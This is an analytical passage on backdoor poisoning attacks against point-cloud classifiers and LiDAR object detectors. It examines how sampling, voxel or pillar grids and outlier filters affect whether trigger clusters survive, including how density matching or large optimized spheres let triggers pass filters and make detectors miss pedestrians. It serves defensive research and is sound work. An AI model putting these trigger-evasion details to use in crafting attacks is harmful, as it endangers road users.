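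A direct test would need to apply each sampling method to the training clouds as well as the test clouds. If farthest-point sampling left one trigger point in every poisoned training sample, the network might learn to respond to that single point. A network trained on larger clusters of trigger points might respond to a single point less reliably. The 5-point results by Xiang and colleagues suggest that one point can be enough, but their networks were trained on random samples that often contained two or three.

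The effect also depends on where in the pipeline the sampling happens. As a preprocessing step, farthest-point sampling discards every point it doesn't choose. PointNet++ uses the same algorithm inside the network to choose the centers of local neighborhoods, then gathers nearby points around each center, up to a set limit, and computes features from each group. A trigger point that isn't a center can still affect the output through its neighborhood. If the neighborhood radius is at least d, every point belongs to some center's group unless the limit on group size excludes it.

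## Voxel grids and pillars

Grid methods divide space into cells and process the points in each cell together. The word "voxelization" is used for two such operations. A voxel-grid filter replaces all the points in a cell with a single point and outputs a point cloud with fewer points. A detector such as PointPillars or SECOND groups the points by cell, keeps up to a set number in each, and passes each group to a small learned encoder network. The filter can therefore remove most of the points in a tight trigger cluster, while the detector's grid can keep them all.

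### One point per cell

The documentation for VTK, a graphics library, describes its voxel-grid filter as subsampling by uniform binning. Open3D, a library for 3D data, has a similar operation that by default averages the positions and features of the points in each cell. Its documentation lists five example points. With cells one unit wide, the default setting would merge the points at (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into one at (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Two more points would merge in a neighboring cell, and the fifth would stay where it is. The three remaining points don't show that two of them replaced pairs, because the filter discards the cloud's density and the shape the points formed inside each cell.

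Some pipelines, such as 3DSSD on nuScenes, keep one of the original points in each cell instead of their average. When a cell contains both trigger points and ordinary ones, averaging produces a point somewhere between them, whereas choosing one at random keeps either an original trigger point or none.

If the filter's cells are 10-centimeter cubes, a ball-shaped cluster 8 centimeters wide can cross at most one cell boundary along each axis, so it touches at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The filter therefore leaves one to eight points, whether the cluster started with 32 points or 500. A ball at a random position avoids the boundaries on any one axis 20 percent of the time, so it lies entirely inside one cell only 0.8 percent of the time. It touches about five cells on average, though 32 random points may miss some of them.

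Unlike random sampling, a grid filter removes the largest share of points where they are densest. Points on a distant wall are spaced well over 10 centimeters apart, so most have a cell to themselves and are kept. The 32-point cluster loses more than 80 percent of its points, so it makes up a smaller share of the cloud afterwards.

The grid filter may still not stop the attack. If a trainer applied it to both training and test data, each poisoned sample would contain a few trigger points, and a few were usually enough in the 5-point tests by Xiang and colleagues. This prediction is based on geometry and experiments on computer-aided-design models, not on measurements of the filter's effect.

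### How a detector fills its cells

Yan and colleagues describe the procedure in SECOND. The software sets aside memory for a fixed number of cells, then goes through the points one by one, adding each to the cell that contains it and opening a new cell if necessary. It stops when it reaches the cell limit. The number of points in each cell is also limited.

The limits vary between versions of the same detector. OpenMMLab, which maintains the toolkit that Parsons and Li used, gives a full configuration for PointPillars in *Learn about Configs*, and NVIDIA publishes another. For SECOND, a note in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.ops.voxelize* recommends a limit of 20,000 cells.

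| Configuration | Cell size in meters | Points per cell | Cells per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, Lang and colleagues | 0.16 × 0.16, full height | 100 | 12,000 |
| PointPillars, OpenMMLab | 0.16 × 0.16, full height | 32 | 16,000 in training, 40,000 in testing |
| PointPillars, NVIDIA | 0.16 × 0.16, full height | 32 | 16,000 in training, 10,000 in testing |
| SECOND, Yan and colleagues | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 high | 35 for cars, 45 for pedestrians and cyclists | 20,000 recommended by OpenMMLab |

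Some later systems run SECOND's layers on a much finer grid. *AEPF*, a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images, uses voxels of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 meters, which have 1/64 of the original volume.

On KITTI, typical scans stay below the limit on cells, but detectors process only the part of each scan within the camera's view, which Lang and colleagues put at about 10 percent. A vehicle needs to detect objects all around it, so its software could have to discard cells under the same limit. If a scan filled 20,000 cells and the detector kept 12,000 of them at random, a trigger confined to one cell would vanish 40 percent of the time. A trigger spread over 100 cells would lose about 40 of them but would almost never disappear completely.

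The order of the points can also determine which ones are kept. Lang and colleagues drop the surplus at random, but software that goes through the points in order tends to keep those near the start of the file. OpenMMLab therefore advises users to shuffle the points first. The published configurations from OpenMMLab and NVIDIA shuffle them in training but not in testing. In a simulated attack, the experimenter usually appends the trigger to the end of the point cloud, so trigger points could be the first dropped from a full cell. In a real scan, their place in the file would depend on the scanner's order, so a simulation could underestimate how many trigger points remain in crowded cells.

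### What the encoder keeps from each cell

The simplest voxel representation, an occupancy grid, records only whether each cell contains any points. Moving a point within its cell doesn't change the grid, and neither does adding a trigger point to a cell that already contains an ordinary point.

PointPillars keeps more. Its encoder receives nine numbers for each point:

- the coordinates x, y and z, and the reflectance
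- the three offsets from the average position of the points in the pillar
- the two horizontal offsets from the center of the pillar

A learned layer converts these numbers into 64 features per point, and the encoder keeps the largest value of each feature across the pillar. The layer receives different numbers for a trigger point 5 centimeters from the pillar's center than for one at the center, so a point's position within the pillar can still affect the output. SECOND's encoder also computes learned features for each point and keeps the largest value of each feature in each voxel.

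Some of the shape inside a cell is still lost. At most 64 points determine a pillar's features, and usually fewer do, for the same reason that PointNet has a limited number of critical points.

Lang and colleagues compared encoders on ordinary KITTI scenes while enlarging the cells from 16 to 28 centimeters. Mean average precision fell by 1.7 points with the PointPillars encoder and 2.5 points with another learned encoder, but by 5.1 to 7.3 points with three hand-designed ones. This suggests that learned encoders recover more of the detail inside large cells. Hand-designed encoders may also record values such as height and reflectance, so they are an imperfect substitute for pure occupancy grids. The experiment also didn't measure what happens to a trigger.

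These encoders mostly discard the number of points in each cell. Duplicating every point in a pillar wouldn't change the average position or the largest feature values. Some versions of SECOND average the points in each voxel instead of taking the largest learned features, and duplication wouldn't change that average either. According to *Point Density Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022), voxel-based detectors typically ignore point density. These detectors can still respond to the pattern of filled and empty cells, which gives later layers a rough outline of the object.

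### A small ball and a large sphere

The 8-centimeter ball touches at most four 16-centimeter pillars and about two on average. PointPillars keeps all 32 of the ball's points unless a pillar exceeds its point limit. If all 32 fell into a pillar that also held ten points from a pedestrian, a limit of 100 would keep all 42 points, while a limit of 32 would discard ten. The 10-centimeter grid filter would cut the ball to eight points or fewer.

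Parsons and Li use a much larger trigger. When they insert it into a scan, it is a sphere with a radius of 1 meter and contains 1,000 points. Seen from above, the sphere covers 3.14 square meters. A pillar covers 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256 square meters, so the sphere spans about 123 pillars, with an average of about eight points in each. If the points fill the sphere evenly, a central pillar contains about 12 and the pillars at the edge contain fewer. The trigger alone therefore doesn't reach either of the usual limits on points per pillar.

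### A trigger optimized without a grid

Parsons and Li wanted a trigger that would work on detectors whose internal details the attacker doesn't know. They optimized it on a stand-in model, 3DSSD, which they trained first on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI. They chose 3DSSD partly because it has no grid. Optimizing the trigger requires measuring how the output changes when each point moves slightly. With a grid, a point that moves slightly usually stays in the same cell, but it jumps to another cell if it crosses a boundary. These jumps make it harder to calculate which way to move the point.

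The trigger began as 250 random points inside the sphere. At each step, the optimization moved the points to make the stand-in model detect a car at the trigger's location with high confidence. Reflectance stayed fixed, but the points could move outside the original sphere. The final shape may therefore not be a uniform sphere, and the calculations that assume one are only approximate.

Parsons and Li fine-tuned a PointPillars model, already trained on KITTI, on a dataset with 16 poisoned, correctly labeled scans. They then tested it by inserting the trigger into 100 scans with a pedestrian and 100 with a cyclist. As a control, they repeated the training and the test with an unoptimized random sphere that had the same size and number of points as the trigger.

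The table gives averages over pedestrians and cyclists. The first column covers cases where the detector missed the person and reported a car nearby. The next column covers cases where it missed the person but reported no car. The total is the sum of the two. The tests on the SECOND detector used different settings, so the rows for the two detectors aren't directly comparable.

| Detector and trigger | Reported as a car | Missed, with no car | Total |
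|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random sphere | 42.0% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| PointPillars, optimized trigger | 73.0% | 26.0% | 99.0% |
| SECOND, random sphere | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84.0% |
| SECOND, optimized trigger | 47.5% | 27.0% | 74.5% |

On PointPillars, optimization raised the rate at which the detector mistook pedestrians for cars by 34 percentage points, and cyclists for cars by 28. This mainly replaced missed detections with false cars and didn't raise the total error rate, because the random sphere had already made the detector miss every pedestrian and cyclist.

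Parsons and Li trained each model only once, and their results suggest that repeated runs could differ considerably. The sphere's average success rate was 73 percent when they poisoned 0.5 percent of the scans, but 61 percent in a separate comparison of trigger shapes, where they poisoned 2 percent and used the same number of trigger points. Poisoning more scans should not weaken the attack, so at least some of the gap probably reflects variation between runs or an unreported difference in settings.

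### Would an unpoisoned detector make the same mistake?

Parsons and Li don't report how an unpoisoned PointPillars or SECOND model responds to either trigger. Without that test, it's unclear how much of their success rates is due to a learned backdoor and how much to the large mass of extra points, which may confuse any detector.

The size of the trigger makes the second effect plausible. PointPillars starts from a typical box for each class, 0.6 by 0.8 meters for a pedestrian and 1.6 by 3.9 meters for a car. The pedestrian's box covers about 19 pillars, the car's about 244 and the spherical trigger about 123. The trigger surrounds the pedestrian and covers about half the area of a car, so even a detector with no backdoor might fail to recognize the pedestrian or report a car instead.

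The optimization adds to this concern because it searched for points that make a clean detector, 3DSSD, detect a car. These points could therefore fool other clean detectors too. In that case, they would be partly an adversarial example, an input designed to cause errors in a model without tampering with its training.

Parsons and Li also trained PointPillars with 360 combinations of poisoning rate, trigger radius and number of copies. The attack generally produced a false car more often as they poisoned more scans, up to about 5 to 10 percent of the training set, which suggests that the detector learned something from the poisoned scans. The total rate of disrupted detections varied much less and was above 80 percent for most combinations. The extra points may therefore be enough to hide a person, while the poisoning makes a false car more likely.

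The loss of clean accuracy is also hard to interpret because a control is missing. Parsons and Li compared the poisoned detectors with the original model before its extra training. Mean average precision fell by 7.7 points with the random sphere and by less with the optimized trigger, and they attribute nearly all of the loss to the extra training. But both detectors were trained on poisoned scans. Giving the original model the same extra training on clean scans would show how much of the loss came from the poison. Testing that retrained model on triggered scans would show how much of the attack depended on the backdoor.

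### Why copying points might help

The inserted trigger's 1,000 points are four copies of the 250 optimized points. Parsons and Li moved each copy by a random distance on the scale of millimeters. They argue that copying helps the trigger survive farthest-point sampling in 3DSSD and the limits on points per cell in the other detectors, and suggest that the random movement lets copies fill neighboring cells.

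Millimeter movements rarely put a copy in a different pillar. If movement along each axis is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter, only about 1 percent of copies end up in a different 16-centimeter pillar, or about seven or eight of the 750 added points. Most of these would land in pillars that already contain trigger points, because 250 points spread evenly through the sphere occupy about 100 of its 123 pillars. With a standard deviation of 5 millimeters, about 5 percent of copies would change pillars.

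Limits on points per cell are also an unlikely explanation, at least for a sphere of this size. The original 250 points average about two per pillar, far below a limit of 32. Farthest-point sampling also does little to preserve near-duplicate points.

However, copies could help the trigger survive the random sampling that 3DSSD does first. Parsons and Li's algorithm appears to insert the copied version during optimization as well. If so, the copies may have helped produce a better trigger rather than helping the finished trigger pass through the pillars.

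Density inside the pillars is another possible explanation, but only where trigger points share a pillar with ordinary ones. In a pillar that contains only trigger points, copying every point equally leaves the average position unchanged and barely changes the largest feature values. In a pillar with five points from a pedestrian and two from the trigger, replacing each trigger point with four copies increases the trigger's weight in the average position from 29 to 62 percent, which changes the offsets the encoder receives for every point in the pillar. Copying can also push a crowded pillar over its point limit, so that some of the pedestrian's points are lost.

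The copying tests are consistent with a modest effect. Each median below covers 90 combinations of poisoning rate and radius on PointPillars.

| Number of trigger points relative to the original | Median rate of false cars |
|---|---|
| Half | 17% |
| The same | 28% |
| Twice as many | 30% |
| Four times as many | 33% |

The largest increase came from restoring the missing half of the original points, not from adding copies. In an evenly filled sphere with a 1-meter radius, 125 points would occupy about 75 pillars and 250 points about 100. Adding near-copies would then fill almost no new pillars. This fits the idea that distinct points matter more than repeated ones, but it isn't conclusive because the tests included radii from 0.1 to 2 meters. At the smallest radius, all the points fall into a few pillars, so the limits would apply.

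A better test would compare 1,000 distinct points with 250 points copied four times, inside the same sphere. If only the distinct points produced an increase, that would suggest that filling more cells matters, while similar results would suggest that density does. An experimenter can copy points in a data file, but an attacker can't multiply a real scanner's returns at will, because the scanner's spacing determines how many an object produces.

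### Pillars and voxels compared

The optimized trigger produced false cars less often on SECOND than on PointPillars, even though Parsons and Li used a stronger attack and a looser definition of success on SECOND. They poisoned 10 percent of the training scans instead of 0.5 percent, enlarged the radius to 1.25 meters, and inserted 1,500 points. They counted a false car as a success if it was within 5 meters of the trigger instead of 3, and loosened the criterion for counting the person as missed.

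Their explanation is that PointPillars merges all heights into one cell, so a dense mass of points produces a strong signal whatever its vertical shape. SECOND divides height into separate voxels, and its early layers can detect that the mass lacks the structure of a car. This explanation is plausible but slightly overstated, because PointPillars still uses each point's height when it computes features, even though it has no separate cell for each level.

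Cell counts support a related explanation, that the trigger filled its cells more densely in PointPillars than in SECOND. If spread evenly over the sphere, the 250 distinct points of the PointPillars trigger would occupy about four-fifths of the pillars it spans, forming an almost solid patch. The larger sphere spans about 510 of the original SECOND voxels, and 300 distinct points would occupy fewer than half of them. It spans about 33,000 of the finer voxels used in *AEPF*, and the same points would occupy less than 1 percent of those. Parsons and Li don't state which voxel size they used, so the trigger could have been moderately patchy or extremely sparse in SECOND's grid.

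Which trigger looks better depends on the confidence threshold. Detectors score every box from 0 to 1, and the table above counts boxes that score at least 0.1. At that threshold, the random sphere outperformed the optimized trigger on SECOND, 56.5 to 47.5 percent. At a threshold of 0.5, the random sphere's rate fell to 8.0 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for the optimized trigger. The random sphere mostly produced false cars with low scores, which many systems would discard, while the optimized trigger produced more that a vehicle might act on.

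A single trigger design thus had some effect on both voxel and pillar grids, although it came from a model with no grid. The attacker didn't need to know the cell size. But the settings differed in too many ways for the experiment to show how much safer voxels are than pillars, or whether they are safer in general.

### Changing the cell size

A search found no experiment that tests the same trigger while changing only the size of a detector's cells. Parsons and Li tested 360 combinations, all with one grid. The search doesn't rule out such a test in two earlier attacks on LiDAR detectors, by Zhang and colleagues (2022) and in *BadLiDet* (2023). *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first as using large objects, such as a ball on a car's roof, to get enough laser returns, and the second as using hand-designed clusters whose returns become unreliable at some angles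 and distances. A trigger's size and its distance from the scanner both affect how many cells it fills, so results at one cell size may not carry over to another trigger or a more distant one.

Lang and colleagues trained PointPillars with five pillar widths from 12 to 28 centimeters, though without triggers. The 1-meter sphere spans about 218 pillars with about five points each at 12 centimeters, and about 40 pillars with 25 points each at 28 centimeters. It covers many pillars at every width in this range, so changing the width seems unlikely to remove it. A small ball would more often share a large pillar with ordinary points, and those points could supply the largest feature values and hide the trigger.

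Larger cells would also harm ordinary detection. Lang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable for cars but fell for pedestrians and cyclists. *HVNet* (2020) explains that large voxels lose fine features and the exact location of small objects. Enlarging the cells as a defense would therefore weaken detection of the people this attack makes the detector miss.

A defender who changes the cell size would normally have to retrain the detector too, because its encoder has learned features for cells of the old size. If the poisoned scans are still in the training data, the network could learn the trigger as it appears on the new grid.

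## Statistical outlier removal and related filters

Engineers use statistical outlier removal to delete stray points produced by 3D scanners. A trigger shaped like a small ball floating beside an object can resemble a group of these points. Whether the filter deletes the ball depends largely on how many neighbors it examines for each point. If that number is smaller than the number of trigger points, each trigger point's neighbors may all be other trigger points, and the calculation then leaves out the empty space around the ball.

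### How the filter works

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, define the filter in three steps:

1. For each point i, find its k nearest neighbors and average the distances to them. Call this average d_i.
2. Calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole cloud.
3. Keep the point if d_i is less than μ + ασ, where α is a multiplier chosen by the engineer. Otherwise delete it.

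The filter sets its threshold from the cloud's own spacing. If the points' average distances to their neighbors have a mean of 5 centimeters and a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, a filter with α = 2 deletes points whose average is 7 centimeters or more. If the cloud were scaled to twice its size, the threshold would be 14 centimeters, and the filter would delete the same points.

This rule limits how much the filter can delete. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + α²) of any set of numbers can lie α or more standard deviations above their mean. The filter can therefore delete at most half the cloud for α = 1 and a fifth for α = 2. Most cluster triggers are far smaller than a fifth of the cloud, so this limit rarely prevents the filter from removing them.

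Engineers choose very different settings. The tutorial *Removing outliers using a StatisticalOutlierRemoval filter* for the Point Cloud Library, a widely used open-source toolkit, sets k to 50 and α to 1. Debian's manual page for the library's command-line program lists defaults of k = 2 and α = 0. With α = 0, the filter would delete every point with an above-average distance, so users presumably have to choose their own value. The effect of statistical outlier removal on a particular trigger is therefore hard to predict without knowing the settings.

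### Four versions of the rule

The backdoor experiments use four different rules under the same or similar names:

- A one-sided filter deletes points whose average distance is too large, as in the definition above. Ning and colleagues used k = 30 and α = 2.
- A two-sided filter also deletes points whose average distance is too small, below μ − ασ. Xiang and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1.
- A fixed-count filter ranks the points by distance to their neighbors and deletes a set number from the top. Gao and colleagues used k = 30 and deleted 100 of 1,024 points.
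- A fixed-radius filter deletes any point that has too few others within a set distance. *iBA* used a minimum of 50 points within a distance of 0.1.

Written descriptions often fail to distinguish the first two clearly. Zhou and colleagues describe a two-sided band in their text, but their equation and algorithm delete only points with large distances. The source code of the Point Cloud Library describes a single upper threshold, while an older page of its documentation, ROS's *StatisticalOutlierRemoval Class Template Reference*, describes a band. The distinction matters for cluster triggers because a one-sided filter never deletes a point for being too close to its neighbors.

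The filters also differ in how many ordinary points they delete. If the average distances were normally distributed, the one-sided filter with α = 2 would delete about 2 percent of a clean cloud, and the two-sided filter with α = 1.1 would delete about 27 percent. These figures are rough because real distances are usually skewed. The fixed-count filter always deletes 100 points, or 9.8 percent of the cloud, even from an object with no outliers.

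### A ten-point ball and 30 neighbors

In a cluster of m trigger points, each point has m − 1 others to count as neighbors. If k is larger than that, at least k − m + 1 of its neighbors must be ordinary points. If every ordinary point is at least a distance g from the cluster, then

d_i ≥ g × (k − m + 1)/k.

Gao and colleagues inserted a ball of about ten points and set the filter's k to 30. Each trigger point had nine others in the ball, so at least 21 of its 30 neighbors came from the object. Its average distance to those 30 neighbors was therefore at least 70 percent of the gap between the ball and the object, however tightly the ball was packed. When they applied the filter during training, the attack's success rate against PointNet++ on ModelNet10 fell from 100 to 17.2 percent.

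When Ning and colleagues also filtered during training with k = 30, the ball trigger's success rate against PointNet on KITTI objects fell from 99.91 to 0.03 percent. Both results fit the idea that a large k exposes a small ball to the filter.

The filter may have been less effective for Gao and colleagues because of where they placed the ball. They centered it at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) in objects scaled to fit a unit sphere, which puts the trigger close to the middle of the object. Where a surface passes through that region, there is hardly any gap for the filter to detect. Some of the 17.2 percent may also have little to do with the trigger, since the wrong labels that remain after filtering could push the network toward the attacker's class on ordinary objects.

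A difference of ten percentage points in success rate between two settings could be ordinary variation. When Gao and colleagues added more kinds of augmentation to the filter, the ball's success rate varied between 4 and 29 percent without a clear pattern. With the filter and random rotation of up to 20 degrees, it ranged from 6 to 30 percent across four networks and three datasets. The attack failed on most inputs in every case.

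Cluster size may also explain why Gao and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier *PointBA* experiments, in which outlier removal hardly affected a ball trigger. The *PointBA* ball made up as many as 51 of a cloud's 1,024 points. The largest k that made a difference there was 20, much smaller than 51. If the filter test used a ball of 51 points, every trigger point's nearest neighbors could all have been inside the ball.

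The results with ten-point balls show that statistical outlier removal can work well against backdoor triggers when k is larger than the number of points in the ball and the ball stands clear of the object. *PointCVaR* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a filter that uses the classifier, is therefore too general when it cites *PointBA* as evidence that statistical outlier removal performs poorly against these triggers.

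### Counting neighbors within a fixed radius

A fixed-radius filter can remove a trigger whose cluster has too few points. The trigger ball in *iBA* had about 20 points, so each could reach the required 50 neighbors only if the object supplied the rest. The ball sat near a corner of the cube that held the object, where most objects have few points. On ModelNet10 with DGCNN, the filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0 percent, and clean accuracy was 92.6 percent.

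The published settings can't be quite right, though. The objects in that experiment fit in a cube with sides of length two. If 1,024 points covered a tabletop with a surface area of four square units, each point would have only about eight others within a distance of 0.1. A filter that required 50 would delete the whole table, and the network could hardly have reached 92.6 percent accuracy with no points to classify. The software may have compared squared distances with 0.1, which would make the true radius 0.32 and give each point about 80 neighbors. The result may still be sound, since a 20-point ball in an empty corner would fail the test at either radius.

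### Thirty-two points and two neighbors

Xiang and colleagues tested the opposite case, with a large cluster and a small k. After random sampling had removed about half of their 32 trigger points, the filter compared each remaining point with its two nearest neighbors. A trigger point had about 15 others in the cluster, so both neighbors were normally trigger points too. The result therefore depended on whether the spacing inside the cluster resembled the spacing on the object, and the gap between the cluster and the object had no effect.

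They fixed the radius of the evenly spaced sphere at 0.04 and adjusted the size of the other three cluster shapes to match each object's density. The table gives success rates with PointNet on the seven pairs of ModelNet40 classes, calculated from their individual results.

| Cluster | Average without filter | Average with filter | Lowest with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced sphere, fixed radius | 94.0% | 31.0% | 2.0% |
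| Random points on a sphere, matched | 96.0% | 93.6% | 90.0% |
| Random points inside a ball, matched | 94.9% | 93.5% | 87.0% |
| Random points on half a sphere, matched | 96.0% | 86.6% | 81.0% |

With PointNet++ and DGCNN, the matched clusters succeeded on at least 80 percent of inputs. The filter ran only on the test inputs.

Xiang and colleagues report that the filter often removed the fixed sphere completely, but not whether its points were too far apart or too close together. The success rates for different objects suggest that they were too close. With the filter, the sphere trigger worked on only 2 percent of sofas, 8 percent of night stands and 9 percent of vases, compared with 63 percent of airplanes. Bulky objects spread the same number of points over more surface, so their points lie farther apart and a small sphere is unusually dense by comparison. If this explanation is right,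 a one-sided filter with the same k would have kept the sphere.

On KITTI, the same sphere survived the filter without any adjustment, succeeding on 97.0 percent of humans and 87.9 percent of vehicles, almost the same as without the filter. Uneven spacing in real scans may explain this. If an object has dense returns in some parts and very few in others, σ becomes large, and the lower limit μ − 1.1σ may fall to zero or below. The filter then can't delete any points for being too dense. The trigger also made up about 11 percent of each KITTI cloud, enough to noticeably affect μ and σ.

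### Why matching the density works

Density matching makes trigger points about as far from their neighbors as ordinary points are. Xiang and colleagues measured each object's typical spacing as the median of its points' average neighbor distances. They then looked for the cluster size that brought the trigger's spacing closest to that value. As a result, the trigger points' average neighbor distances fall near the middle of the range the filter accepts.

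Random sampling roughly preserves the match, because it increases the point spacing of the cluster and the object by a similar factor. The match also doesn't have to be exact, because a few trigger points are usually enough to activate the backdoor. If the filter deleted a quarter of the 16 trigger points left after sampling, 12 would remain.

Density matching should be less effective when k exceeds the number of trigger points, since each trigger point's average neighbor distance then includes the gap to the object. Xiang and colleagues matched density using the four nearest neighbors and filtered using the two nearest, so they did not test matched clusters against a filter with a large k.

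They also argue that a real object would match automatically because the scanner samples everything at a steady rate. That seems reasonable for a ball at the same distance as the pedestrian carrying it, but spacing also depends on the angle of a surface. The experiments didn't test the argument because the trigger points were digital.

### When sampling leaves fewer than three points

A filter with k = 2 can still expose a trigger cluster if fewer than three of its points remain when the filter runs, because each remaining point then has at least one ordinary point among its two nearest neighbors.

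With a five-point cluster and sampling that keeps half the cloud, the chance that fewer than three trigger points remain is

(1 + 5 + 10)/32 = 50 percent.

The three terms give the number of ways to keep none, one or two of the five points. Xiang and colleagues make the same calculation and report that the filter cut the success rate by roughly half, as predicted.

The chance of keeping fewer than three points drops to 5.5 percent for a 10-point cluster and 0.4 percent for a 15-point cluster. In the experiment, the success rates of all three attacks stayed above 80 percent once the cluster had at least 15 points. The results for 10 points were less reliable than expected from the 5.5 percent figure alone, perhaps because a cluster reduced to three or four points can have very uneven spacing. Even a filter with k = 2 thus raised the number of points the attacker needed from five or fewer to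 between 10 and 15.

### What 30 neighbors would do to the larger cluster

If Xiang and colleagues had used k = 30, the same arithmetic would apply. Before sampling, each of the 32 trigger points has 31 others, enough to supply all 30 of its nearest neighbors. After sampling, about 16 trigger points remain, each with only 15 others, so at least 15 of its neighbors must come from the object. Because sampling is random, the number of remaining trigger points varies, but it is between 10 and 22 about 98 percent of the time, which means at least 9 to 21 neighbors come from the object.

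Whether the filter deletes the cluster also depends on the gap between the cluster and the object. Suppose an object's ordinary points have an average neighbor distance of 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A one-sided filter with α = 2 then has a threshold of 0.17. If a trigger point's 15 neighbors in the cluster are 0.09 away on average, and its 15 neighbors on the object are 0.30 away, its overall average is 0.195 and the filter deletes it. If the neighbors on the object are only 0.15 away, the overall average is 0.12 and the filter keeps the point. In this example, the filter deletes the point only if its neighbors on the object are more than 0.25 away on average.

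Xiang and colleagues placed their clusters close enough to the object for a single bounding box to contain both, at a distance they describe as moderate. In a separate test without a filter, a cluster placed very close to the chairs still succeeded on 89 percent of inputs, so an attacker could narrow the gap without making the attack much less effective. A larger k would probably remove some of the 32-point clusters, depending on their position.

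A search found no experiment that tested this. Xiang and colleagues report results only for k = 2, and Gao and colleagues tested k = 30 with a much smaller ball. The experiment would be simple to run and would show whether the high success rates of matched clusters reflect a real weakness in outlier removal or mainly the choice of k.

### DUP-Net

Zhou and colleagues designed DUP-Net to protect classifiers from adversarial examples. It applies the outlier filter, then passes the remaining points to a neural network that fills in the surface, turning 1,024 points into 2,048. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) explains that the filter makes the cloud sparser and the network restores its density, so that the result approximates the original object.

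With PointNet, the best version of the defense eliminated 83.8 percent of attacks that shifted points, 50.0 percent of one type of attack that added points, and 9.0 percent of attacks that removed 200 points. Zhou and colleagues checked which points the filter deleted in 300 test clouds. In most of them, the deleted points included a larger share of adversarial points than a random deletion would have.

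These results don't carry over directly to backdoors. Zhou and colleagues argue that the filter is harder to attack because it either keeps or deletes each point, which blocks the gradient calculations used to optimize an adversarial example. A backdoor attacker doesn't need those calculations, because the classifier learns its response to the trigger during training and the trigger only has to get through the filter. Even for adversarial examples, *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) found that combining the filter with a network that adds points was fragile, because small movements of the points could still mislead that network.

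Adding points can't remove a trigger that the filter missed. It might strengthen the trigger, because the network creates new points around its input points and could turn a few surviving trigger points into a denser cluster. If the filter deleted the whole trigger, the added points are unlikely to bring it back.

The two available tests of DUP-Net against ball triggers gave opposite results. When Gao and colleagues used DUP-Net during training, the ball's success rate on ModelNet10 was 14.4 percent with PointNet++. They measured a similar rate, 17.2 percent, with outlier removal alone, which suggests that outlier removal accounted for most of DUP-Net's effect. In *iBA*, the ball succeeded on 100 percent of inputs despite DUP-Net, on the same dataset but with DGCNN instead of PointNet++.

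The choice of k could explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues appear to have kept their usual filter with k = 30 and added the second step. If the DUP-Net test in *iBA* used a small k, such as the k = 2 chosen by Xiang and colleagues, the 20 trigger points would have had only each other as neighbors. This is only one possibility, because the ball's size and position and the type of network also differed. But filter settings do seem to matter, since a fixed-radius filter in *iBA* completely stopped the same ball on the same network.

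IF-Defense, another defense described in the 2023 survey, also begins with outlier removal. It then moves the remaining points toward an estimate of the object's surface and spreads them more evenly. These steps could distort a ball trigger that passed the filter, but they could also pull the trigger's points closer to the object, leaving a smaller gap for later filters to detect.

### The order of the steps

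The number of trigger points left when the filter runs depends on the earlier processing steps. The table tracks a tight 32-point trigger cluster, far from the object, through these steps and gives the smallest number of ordinary points that each trigger point can have among its neighbors.

| Step before the filter | Trigger points left | With k = 2 | With k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 | 0 |
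| Random sampling of half the cloud | About 16 | 0 | About 15 |
| 10-centimeter grid filter, 8-centimeter ball | 1 to 8 | 0 to 2 | 23 to 30 |
| Farthest-point sampling, if it keeps one point | 1 | 2 | 30 |

A grid filter followed by an outlier filter can delete a cluster that neither would remove alone. For example, a ball 8 centimeters wide containing 32 points might float 40 centimeters from flat surfaces that have a point every 5 centimeters. With k = 30, the surface points have an average neighbor distance of about 11 centimeters. The ball's points have an average of at most 8 centimeters, because all their neighbors are inside the ball, so a one-sided outlier filter alone would keep them.

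If a 10-centimeter grid filter runs first, the surfaces have a point about every 10 centimeters, and the average neighbor distance for ordinary points rises to about 22 centimeters. The ball has at most eight points left, so at least 23 of each trigger point's 30 neighbors lie 40 centimeters away or more, and the average for trigger points is at least 31 centimeters. With a standard deviation of 4 centimeters and α = 2, the threshold would be 30 centimeters, and the filter would delete the whole ball.

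If the steps were reversed, the outlier filter would keep all 32 points and the grid filter would reduce them to a few, which might still be enough to activate the backdoor. This comparison is a calculation, since none of the outlier-removal experiments above used a grid filter. The result also depends on the gap, and a ball held against a pedestrian's body could pass through both filters in either order.

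A small k would also weaken the combination. With k = 2, a remaining trigger point must have an ordinary point among its neighbors only if the grid filter leaves no more than two trigger points. Based on the number of cells that an 8-centimeter ball touches, this would happen at only about 10 percent of positions.

Random sampling before the filter should help in the same way, because it leaves fewer trigger points, which makes the ball easier to detect with k = 30. The geometry therefore can't explain why the ball's success rate rose when Gao and colleagues added sampling to outlier removal and rotation.

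Farthest-point sampling can make a trigger harder for a later outlier filter to detect because it spreads out the ordinary points. If every remaining point is at least 50 centimeters from its nearest neighbor, a lone trigger point 60 centimeters from the object is no longer unusual, and the filter may keep it. Running the outlier filter first avoids this problem for small triggers because the object's points are still close together, which makes the gap stand out.

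### From single objects to street scenes

All the measured results above come from isolated objects. A street scene is harder to filter with a single threshold because points get sparser with distance. If the average neighbor distance over a whole scene has a mean of 15 centimeters and a standard deviation of 30 centimeters, the threshold at α = 1 is 45 centimeters. A ball 20 centimeters from a nearby pedestrian would probably pass even with a large k, and the filter would delete many ordinary points from distant cars and people. Cutting out each object before filtering would give a more suitable threshold, but a detector has to find the objects first.

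Outlier removal can also miss large triggers. Parsons and Li's sphere has 1,000 points, far more than any k in these experiments, so most of its points would have only other trigger points as neighbors. With k = 2, a trigger point's nearest neighbors would normally be its own near-copies, so its average neighbor distance would be tiny. A one-sided filter would keep such points. A two-sided filter could delete them for being too close together, but in the example scene its lower limit would be below zero, so it would keep them too.

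## Ground removal and cropping

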